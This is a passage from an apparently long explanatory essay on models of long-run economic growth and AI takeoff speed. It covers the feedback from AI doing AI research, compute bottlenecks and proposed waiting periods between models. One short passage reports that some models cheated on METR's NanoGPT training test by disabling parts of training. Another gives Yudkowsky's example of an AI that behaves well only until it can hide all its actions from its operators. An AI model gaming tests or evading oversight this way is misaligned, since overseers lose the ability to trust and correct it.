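| AD 1–1500 | 1,130 years |
| 1500–1800 | 280 years |
| 1800–1900 | 120 years |
| 1960–1970 | 34 years |

With farming, the economy's doubling time stayed near a thousand years for more than five thousand years. If farming had caused only a one-time jump, the doubling time would have gone back to many thousands of years once farmers had filled the land.

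### A sequence of growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) treats the history of world output as a few long periods of steady growth with transitions between them. The May 2000 revision uses 54 estimates of world output, most of them from the economic historian Brad DeLong, who inferred early income per head from population growth. For dates before 10,000 BC, Hanson instead used other population estimates, of about ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC.

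A sum of exponentials bends when a faster-growing term overtakes a slower one, as the average price of light did when electricity overtook gas. To let some transitions be more gradual than others, Hanson combined each pair of neighbouring modes, *x* and *y*, as

(*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

With *a* = 1 this is a plain sum. A higher *a* makes the transition sharper, and an *a* near zero makes it very slow. If the old mode grows at rate *g*₁ and the new one at *g*₂, the growth rate *t* years after the two are equal is

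*g*₁ + (*g*₂ − *g*₁)/(1 + *e*^(−*a*(*g*₂ − *g*₁)*t*))

The growth rate therefore takes 4.4/(*a*(*g*₂ − *g*₁)) years to go from a tenth to nine tenths of the way between the two rates. The last column gives this time, calculated from Hanson's estimates.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became the larger part | *a* | Length of transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | | |
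| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 2.4 | about 2,400 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 0.094 | about 430 years |

The slope ratios are about 250 for farming and 140 for industry. The farming transition took more years, but it was over within three doublings at the new rate, while the industrial transition would last nearly seventy. Hanson suggests that farming replaced hunting because the two competed for the same land and labour, while farming and industry helped each other grow.

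A new, faster mode of growth can exist on a small scale long before it affects total output. Around 1750, world output doubled about once a century, but the number of scientific journals was already doubling every 15 years.

This model's average error is 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, a curve whose doubling time keeps shrinking. But Hanson's model has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has about three, so some of the better fit comes simply from having more of them. The 6.3-year doubling time is also extrapolated from an unfinished transition, since the world economy was doubling only about every 15 years when Hanson wrote.

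Hanson also estimated that if a fourth mode sped up growth by as much as earlier modes did, output would double every one to three weeks. The forecast relies on three ratios, one of which compares early human growth with the growth of animal brains. The same method implies that the new mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996, judging by how much output grew during the hunting and farming modes.

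### More people, more ideas

Kremer's own explanation has no separate modes. Let output be *Ap*^*α*, where *A* is technology, *p* is population and the amount of land is fixed. Population grows until income per head falls back to subsistence, so it is proportional to *A*^(1/(1−*α*)). Everyone has the same chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists, so technology grows at a rate proportional to the number of people:

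growth rate of *A* = *cp*

growth rate of *p* = *cp*/(1 − *α*)

In Kremer's model, better technology feeds more people, who invent more technology. The population's growth rate doubles whenever population doubles, so population follows a hyperbola over time. Kremer also compared societies that were isolated from each other and found that those with larger initial populations later had faster growth in technology and population. This supports the mechanism but does not show that population was the main influence on world growth.

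Growth can still accelerate even if ideas get harder to find. In the research equation used earlier for computer chips, *β* measures how much harder each further gain becomes. With *λ* = 1, Kremer's simple model still accelerates as long as *β* is below 1/(1 − *α*), or about 3 if land's share of income is a third. Bloom and colleagues estimate *β* at 3.1 for the American economy in the published version of their study, just above that limit. Adding capital to the model and lowering land's share to a tenth raises the limit to 10, so whether the model predicts acceleration depends heavily on these assumptions.

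Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, added chance to this kind of model. In simplified form,

growth rate of *y* = *sy*^*B* + *δ* + random shocks

Here *y* is world output, *s* sets the strength of the feedback and *δ* allows for steady decay. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential. If *B* is above zero, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, as in Kremer's simple model, where *B* is 1. The shocks accumulate, so a plague or a lucky invention can shift the timing of all later growth by centuries.

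Roodman estimated *B* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, from world output since 10,000 BC. At that value, each doubling takes about two thirds as long as the one before. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, so the next doubling would take 13 years, the one after that nine, and output would become infinite after about 41 years. The full model gives a median date of 2047. Roodman does not believe output can become infinite, and takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than standard growth theory assumes.

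The model also provides a test of whether the industrial revolution was a large random shock. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) fits the model to the data before each date and checks how unusual the next observation is. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths, and the next two observations, for 1870 and 1913, were also above the 90th. If the model were right, three such results in a row would appear in only about one history in a hundred. The nineteenth century therefore looks like a real change in growth, even compared with a trend that was already accelerating.

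### Why the ancient data matter

In Hanson's model the growth rate stays constant for most of the farming era, while in Roodman's it rises with every doubling. World population grew about 60-fold between 4000 BC and 1500, so in Roodman's model, with a *B* of 0.55, its growth rate should have risen about tenfold. In Kremer's figures, population grew 0.07% a year in the first thousand years of that period and 0.09% a year in the last five hundred, which fits a constant rate much better.

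But if the comparison starts in 10,000 BC, growth became about 20 times as fast, and a *B* of 0.55 predicts a 13-fold rise. Nearly all of that acceleration happened before 3000 BC. The answer depends on whether the slow growth before 3000 BC belongs to the same process as the later growth or to an earlier mode. The better-documented centuries after 1500 don't help much, because growth speeds up gradually over that period in both accounts.

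In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) argues that the early figures cannot support either conclusion. Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Most of his figures from 10,000 BC onward come from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who jokingly admitted that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

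Errors in the population estimates could reverse this result. In Kremer's figures, population doubled every 1,850 years between 10,000 BC and AD 1 and every 1,130 years from then until 1500, which looks like acceleration. If the population in AD 1 was one and a half times the estimate, the doubling times would be 1,670 and 2,040 years, which would mean growth slowed.

Garfinkel fitted the growth rate of population to its size using data up to 1700. The interval for *B* ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which is consistent with both exponential growth and a substantial acceleration.

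Hanson's hunting mode has similar problems. Roodman checked the source of the figure of half a million people and found that the population density and land area given there multiply to 9.65 million. That is more than twice the usual estimate for 10,000 BC, so using it would leave no growth during the hunting era.

In the discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are very noisy. He argued that discarding them removes evidence both for and against continuous acceleration, and that the slow growth of that period was part of the evidence against it. He considers acceleration with random shocks simpler than three exponentials and a better fit to the data after 1500.

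Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting a few centuries need not look like the sum of two exponentials. Foragers, farmers and industrial workers also lived in such different economies that a single equation seems unlikely to fit them all. Crops from the Americas, such as potatoes and maize, may have caused much of the population growth after 1500, which would make that growth partly a one-time gain. Garfinkel thinks both accounts are plausible, so the disagreement is largely about how much weight to give simplicity versus historians' descriptions.

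Roodman is open to the idea that growth changed pace at separate points, but doubts that this makes another speedup much less likely. In Hanson's account, each new growth mode is much faster than the last, and a further series of them would also approach infinite growth.

### Did output ever double without a slower doubling first?

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) looks for sudden changes in the growth rate by checking whether world output ever doubled in some number of years without having already doubled within a period four times as long. Christiano had proposed this kind of comparison to define a slow AI takeoff.

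Smooth acceleration would normally not trigger the test. On a hyperbola, each doubling takes 2^*B* times as long as the next, so one doubling can take more than four times as long as the next only if *B* is above 2. The ratio between successive doubling times is 2 in Kremer's simple model and about 1.5 in Roodman's. A positive result is therefore evidence of a bend, a large shock or bad data.

AI Impacts found two apparent cases in which economic growth changed pace. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, and had probably never before doubled within 24,000 years, though there are few estimates from that time. The three centuries after 1300 came close to qualifying, but only because output had fallen between 1100 and 1300, and they didn't qualify because of an earlier doubling.

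The industrial revolution is not on the list. Growth became far faster, but gradually enough that a slower doubling always came before a faster one. A large change in the growth rate can therefore come with plenty of warning.

The two ancient cases are weak evidence of the opposite, because they come from the figures that Garfinkel distrusts. Kremer gives a population of 7 million in 4000 BC and 14 million in 3000 BC. If the population in 4000 BC was really 9 million, the clearer of the two cases disappears.

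### Growth since 1960

The recent record is much more reliable, and it shows no further acceleration. The growth rate of world population peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. Kremer's mechanism assumes that extra output leads to extra people, but in rich societies parents have fewer children. In an extended version of Kremer's model that allows for this, population growth eventually declines.

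Growth in total output has slowed less because income per head kept rising. Still, the world economy has doubled about three times since 1960, and with a *B* of 0.55 its doubling time should have fallen by about two thirds. Instead, the most recent doubling took 19 years, longer than the 15 that Hanson reported in 2000. Hanson's model did not predict this either, since its fitted curve implies a doubling time of about 12.5 years by 2019.

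Three doublings of output without acceleration are stronger evidence against continuous acceleration than a thousand years without it in antiquity, when output may not have doubled once. Roodman replies that earlier slowdowns ended in new bursts of innovation, and that nobody can tell whether this one is permanent or will last a century or so. Christiano agrees that decades of slower growth make further stagnation more likely, but renewed acceleration is still his best single guess. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the long record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth.

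Even steady exponential growth may be the wrong baseline for productivity. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find that productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. A gain of two points a year is 2% growth when productivity stands at 100, but only 1% when it reaches 200. A falling percentage rate would then be normal and need no special explanation.

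The earlier paper *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) reports that the yearly gain in productivity increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. On that reading, productivity plotted on an ordinary scale follows a straight line that bends upward every century or two. Straight lines fitted to a smooth curve would bend too, so these dates do not prove that the changes were sudden.

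## Does a lasting rise in growth rate matter more than a jump for AI takeoff?

Over most of a takeoff, a lasting rise in growth rate matters more than a jump, because the lead it creates keeps growing, while a jump's lead stays fixed. If growth rises to 1.9 times the old rate, METR's central estimate for Anthropic, it takes less than six months to match a five-month jump like that of Claude Mythos Preview. The comparison changes if AI does the research that improves AI, because a jump can then cause a lasting rise in growth rate. It also changes if a dangerous level of ability is close, because a jump can reach it without warning.

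### Christiano and Yudkowsky

People argued about jumps in AI long before they had a trend to measure. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a 2008 debate between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. Hanson expected many inventions to build on one another over decades, as in the farming and industrial revolutions. Yudkowsky thought AI could pull ahead much more abruptly.

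Paul Christiano set out the best-known case against a jump in a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output took 19 years to double after 2000, so a four-year doubling means growth almost five times as fast, and a one-year doubling means growth 19 times as fast. Even a "slow" takeoff would therefore be a very large rise in the growth rate, and Christiano expects it to end in explosive growth. He doubts that growth would go from a few percent a year to thousands of percent without passing through 30% on the way.

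Christiano mainly argues that a worse version of a technology is easier to build than a good one, and that a slightly worse version of very powerful AI would have almost as large an effect. He therefore expects someone to build the worse version first, and expects it to have already changed the world by the time the better one arrives. He thinks this pattern has held very well throughout the history of technology, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

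Human evolution looks like a counterexample to steady progress, since chimpanzees have similar brains but almost no technology. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science or build machines, and a trait that isn't being selected for can change abruptly. AI developers do try to make their systems useful, so usefulness should rise more steadily.

In a 2021 commentary on the essay, Yudkowsky accepted that every powerful AI will have a slightly weaker predecessor but denied that the predecessor must have nearly as much effect. For example, the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, but an hour earlier an almost identical pile of uranium and graphite could not. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, contained few new ideas but far outperformed earlier programs. Chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but have made no progress toward reaching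 the Moon.

Yudkowsky also objected to using world output as the measure. Regulation and slow adoption keep new technology from affecting the economy quickly, so he expected growth to stay ordinary until an AI could get around those barriers. If he is right, Christiano's four-year doubling may never happen, and its absence would not mean AI is still weak.

The record since then fits Christiano's view better in measured ability. The reasoning models of 2024 and Mythos Preview were each about five months ahead of an existing trend, while AI Impacts counts a discontinuity as large only if it is at least a hundred years ahead. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds no convincing reason to put the chance of a large jump above its very low base rate for all technologies, though it treats the question as open. But a smooth record so far is weak evidence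 against Yudkowsky's argument, which is about what happens once AI passes some threshold in what it can do in the world.

### When a jump causes a bend

In the technologies covered so far, people did the research. The research equation relates their effort *R* to the level *A* of the technology:

growth rate of *A* = *αR*^*λ* *A*^(−*β*)

Here *λ* allows for duplicated work and *β* for ideas getting harder to find. Now suppose AI takes over all the research on AI software and runs on a fixed number of chips. If software that is twice as good does twice as much research, then *R* is proportional to *A*, and

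growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*^(*λ*−*β*)

If *λ* equals *β*, growth is steady and the lead from a jump is permanent. If *λ* is smaller, each gain slows the next one, and the lead fades. If *λ* is larger, a jump raises the growth rate as well as the level.

The table follows hypothetical software whose level used to double every year. The jump equals one year of progress at that old rate. On the feedback paths, *λ* exceeds *β* by 0.5, so the growth rate doubles each time the level quadruples. The figures show total progress since the start, measured in years of progress at the old rate.

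| Years elapsed | Jump, no feedback | Doubled growth rate | Feedback, no jump | Feedback after the same jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 12.3 |
| 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 5.8 | past the infinite point |

Feedback alone starts more slowly than the fixed bend but overtakes it after about 2.3 years. Its level reaches infinity after 2.9 years, or after 2.0 years with the jump. Real software would hit a limit first, such as a shortage of chips or the minimum computation a task needs, so the last rows show only how steep the curve becomes.

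Without feedback, the one-year jump still leaves software one year ahead after two years. With feedback, the lead grows to about nine years, since software that jumped has made 12.3 years of progress, compared with 3.4 for software that did not. In calendar time, the jump brings every later stage forward by only about ten months, because software with feedback but no jump takes that long to make its first year of progress.

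### Is the feedback strong enough?

The condition *λ* > *β* is the same as *λ*/*β* > 1. This ratio, often called *r*, is the number of times the software's efficiency eventually doubles for each doubling of research effort. Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, have used a central estimate of about 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which leaves open whether the condition holds. Epoch AI's estimates for different kinds of software also vary, from below 1 for a chess program to above 1 for image recognition.

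These estimates have deeper problems. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), they measure how much research reduces the computation needed to train a model of a given ability, and nobody knows whether the computation needed to run models falls at a similar rate. An automated research force depends on both. The data also come from years in which computing power grew very quickly. Some improvements, such as the transformer, the network design behind most current models, help much more at large scale than at small scale. Some gains attributed to research may therefore have needed the extra chips, which would make the estimates too high for a period when the number of chips is fixed.

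AI takes over research gradually. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of complementary tasks, so slow work on one task holds back the rest. In this model, a 1% rise in the level of AI technology gives *η*% more research per chip and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by *μ*%.

In the extreme case, research needs every task in a fixed proportion. If people still have to do a tenth of the tasks and all the researchers move to that tenth, research can go at most ten times as fast, no matter how many AI systems do the rest. Once AI work is plentiful, only *μ* matters, and the condition for accelerating growth becomes *λμ* > *β*. An AI that gets cheaper every month but never learns the last few tasks would speed up research by a large factor, which would then level off.

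Computing power for experiments is the other possible bottleneck. The disagreement is about the *elasticity of substitution* between researchers and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is high, many AI researchers can make up for scarce chips by choosing experiments more carefully, but if it is near zero, adding researchers barely speeds up progress without more chips.

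Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use the records of AI companies to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour. In their baseline model, the two are strong substitutes. In their alternative model, which accounts for the growing computing power needed for experiments at the scale of the leading models, the elasticity is about zero. Their data on research computing and wages are limited, and they plan randomised trials to settle the question. For now, the choice between the models depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

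There may be ways around a shortage of chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* lists better extrapolation from small experiments, cheaper experiments, approaches that rely less on computing, and advances that need no experiments at all. Any of these might still not be enough.

In a middle case, AI feedback produces a lasting rise in the growth rate without an explosion. Suppose labour and computing power matter equally, so that research effort is proportional to the square root of their product. Doubling AI labour with a fixed number of chips then raises research effort by a factor of only 1.4, and the condition becomes *λ*/2 > *β*. If the ratio of *λ* to *β* is 1.2 when both inputs grow together, it falls to 0.6 when only labour grows. Feedback then cannot sustain itself, but it still amplifies growth from other sources. Each percentage point that additional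 chips add to the growth rate becomes 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5, points, because the better software does more research.

### What a doubled pace requires

Cotra starts from METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled and calculates that the researchers must be much more than twice as fast.

A model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the quality of its algorithms. If only the algorithms start improving faster, they must improve three times as fast to double the total growth rate if they used to supply half of the growth, or two and a half times as fast if they supplied two thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three because the size of the speedup and AI's contribution to it are uncertain.

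Better algorithms need experiments as well as researchers. If the two have equal weight, as in the middle case above, labour has to rise by the square of the speedup, so a speedup of two to three times requires four to nine times as much labour.

That would be enough to start the faster pace but not to keep it. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so labour has to keep growing faster too. But companies are hiring at about the same rate as before. Cotra estimates that after several months at the new pace, the necessary gain would be about tenfold, with a wide margin either way. That is close to the twelvefold gain that some Anthropic staff report.

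A hypothetical example shows how quickly AI's productivity gains must grow to sustain a faster growth rate. Suppose algorithms used to improve at a steady pace while labour and computing power both doubled every year. Doubling that pace requires AI to make labour four times as productive on the first day. To hold the new pace for a year, total research effort must quadruple rather than double. If computing power still only doubles, effective labour must grow eightfold. Hiring supplies a factor of two, so the productivity gain from AI has to rise from fourfold to 16-fold within the year. If it stays at fourfold, growth drifts back towards its old rate.

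Cotra compares tenfold labour to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. Hiring ten times as many people would speed up the work less, because they have to coordinate and some steps must wait for others. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved this speedup by hiring any number of people.

The AI systems that supply this labour are improving, so the gain could keep rising by itself. If it does, and the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads within a year to superintelligence, or AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Mowshowitz reads the same evidence similarly, and cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and may nearly automate it by the end of the year.

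The acceleration compounds only if the same condition as before holds. With equal weights and a fixed number of chips, *λ*/*β* would have to be above two, which is inside Davidson's range but well above the central estimate. Compounding is possible at a lower ratio because the number of chips is growing, and an AI that takes over whole tasks may become useful to researchers faster than it becomes efficient. Still, a doubled pace today is not by itself evidence that the pace will double again.

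Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot judge how carefully METR was able to look for them. Recent forecasts have tended to be too low. For example, Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### Reasons to expect less

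The feedback depends on AI that can do research, which involves much work that no test can check. Naam finds that AI is far less capable in everyday work at OpenAI and Google than benchmarks imply. For the same models at 80% reliability, the benchmark-based time horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario, a detailed forecast of a fast takeoff, overestimates the internal figures by factors of 111 and 114.

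If these figures are right, and OpenAI's internal horizon is growing as slowly as Naam finds, AI can take over a smaller share of research tasks than benchmarks suggest, and that share is growing more slowly. In the task model, this would mean a lower *μ*. But Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures, so his results do not directly contradict METR's. A company could also speed up its research a good deal with AI that manages only short tasks, if people break the work into short tasks.

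METR tested the feedback more directly by asking AI agents to improve the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that enthusiasts compete to train as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, people have put about $250,000 worth of effort into the problem. Using the agents was worthwhile only up to a few thousand dollars of spending, and their autonomous work had barely improved the record. One reviewer admired a low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5 but described most of the other changes as parameter tweaking. Some models cheated, for example by switching off parts of training just before the finish. The newest models METR tested were GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and several stronger models have come out since, so the result is better evidence about how late the feedback started than about how strong it is now.

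Others accept fast progress but expect a later or slower transformation. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, doubts that an intelligence explosion will come soon. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI's effects will unfold only as fast as people and organisations change, even if its abilities keep improving quickly.

Slow adoption is a good reason to expect economic growth to speed up late and gradually. It is a weaker reason to expect a slow takeoff in AI research, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research the day training finishes, without having to persuade customers or satisfy regulators. Progress could therefore be very fast inside a few companies while economic growth elsewhere stays ordinary, which is close to the future that Yudkowsky described.

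The growth models behind all these calculations have been checked only against growth of a few percent a year, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* points out. They may not hold for an intelligence explosion, in which growth would be many times faster.

### When a jump matters more

The calculation of when faster growth overtakes a jump is based on total progress, but some dangers depend on whether AI has reached a particular level. Suppose evaluators can recognise a model that is one year of progress, at the old growth rate, short of a dangerous ability, and they need the remaining time to prepare. If the growth rate doubles, they have six months instead of a year, and if it quadruples, they have three months. A jump equal to that year of progress or more leaves them no time to prepare.

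Yudkowsky gives an example in which even steady progress could produce no visible warning. An AI that can hide only 95% of its actions from its operators has reason to behave well, because they would catch it if it misbehaved. A slight rise in ability could let it hide everything, which would remove that reason and could change its behaviour completely.

A jump can also matter because of competition. A developer that finds an important idea and keeps it secret gains a lead over its rivals. Without feedback, this lead would stay the same size until they found the idea too, but feedback makes it grow. The last two columns of the table above could describe two companies that differ only in a one-year jump. After two years, one is ahead of the other by nine years of past progress. The lead in calendar time is only ten months, but that may be long enough for the leader to use its advantage if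 its AI has become far more capable than anyone else's.

So far no company has gained a lead of that kind. Even Mythos Preview was only a month or two ahead of the trend across companies on most public benchmarks. Researchers change jobs, companies publish some of what they learn, and others can copy a model's behaviour from its outputs, so a jump by one developer tends to become a smaller, more gradual gain for all of them.

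People have time to notice a lasting rise in growth rate, but sometimes only a little. METR needed a year of data to estimate that the slope ratio at Anthropic was between 1.5 and 2.8. If growth had been compounding during that year, the estimate would have been out of date when it appeared.

A rise in growth rate can also be temporary, and its lasting effect is then the same as a jump's. If AI's time horizon doubled every three and a half months for two years, instead of every seven, and then went back to the old pace, it would stay about 11 times as long as on the old trend. That gain equals two extra years of progress at the old pace.

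### One-off delays and limits on pace

The same arithmetic applies to slowing AI down. A one-time delay is a jump backwards, while a limit on pace lowers the growth rate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for limiting the pace so that risk prevention has time to keep up with AI's abilities. He hoped to gain a year or two. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (late November 2026), he rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable but proposed a speed limit, in which companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help develop later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version and has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

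*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effects with a takeoff model built by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's latest model to calculate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence. The waiting periods in the table apply to every new AI model throughout the takeoff.

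| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | about 2 months (60–90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (60–90 days) | 126 days |

In the model, postponing one pretraining run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 6% of the postponement, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Research continues in the meantime, so the run starts with six more weeks of algorithmic progress, which makes up for most of the lost time.

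A repeated wait causes more delay than a single one because each generation of models has to go through it. The total delay is still modest, since researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker, while a new model is held back. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, reaches a similar judgment with simpler reasoning. If six more generations remain, six waits of 14 days add up to at most 84 days. Häggström compares Anthropic's offer to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the driver should stop.

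How much of the research a measure affects matters as much as whether it is a one-off delay or a limit on pace, and both contribute to the large gap between two days and four months. The six-week delay stops one activity at one company. If all AI research stopped for six weeks, every later date would come about six weeks later, which is a longer delay than a 14-day wait achieves in Lifland's projections. The two sets of estimates also use the same family of models, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

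Lifland considers the waiting periods promising but too short, and is more hopeful about a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. A cap limits research effort directly, whereas a waiting period only makes the AIs used in it slightly out of date. The AI Futures Project would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei fears that a pause would let authoritarian states develop powerful AI first.

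Progress would have to be a third slower throughout to gain the extra year that Amodei hoped for on a path that would otherwise take two years. A 60-day wait gains about four months.

By slowing takeoff, limits on pace give researchers more time with each later model, including those just below a dangerous level, when tests are most informative about what the next model might do. A pause now gives researchers more time with today's models instead, so comparing the two only by days gained misses this advantage.
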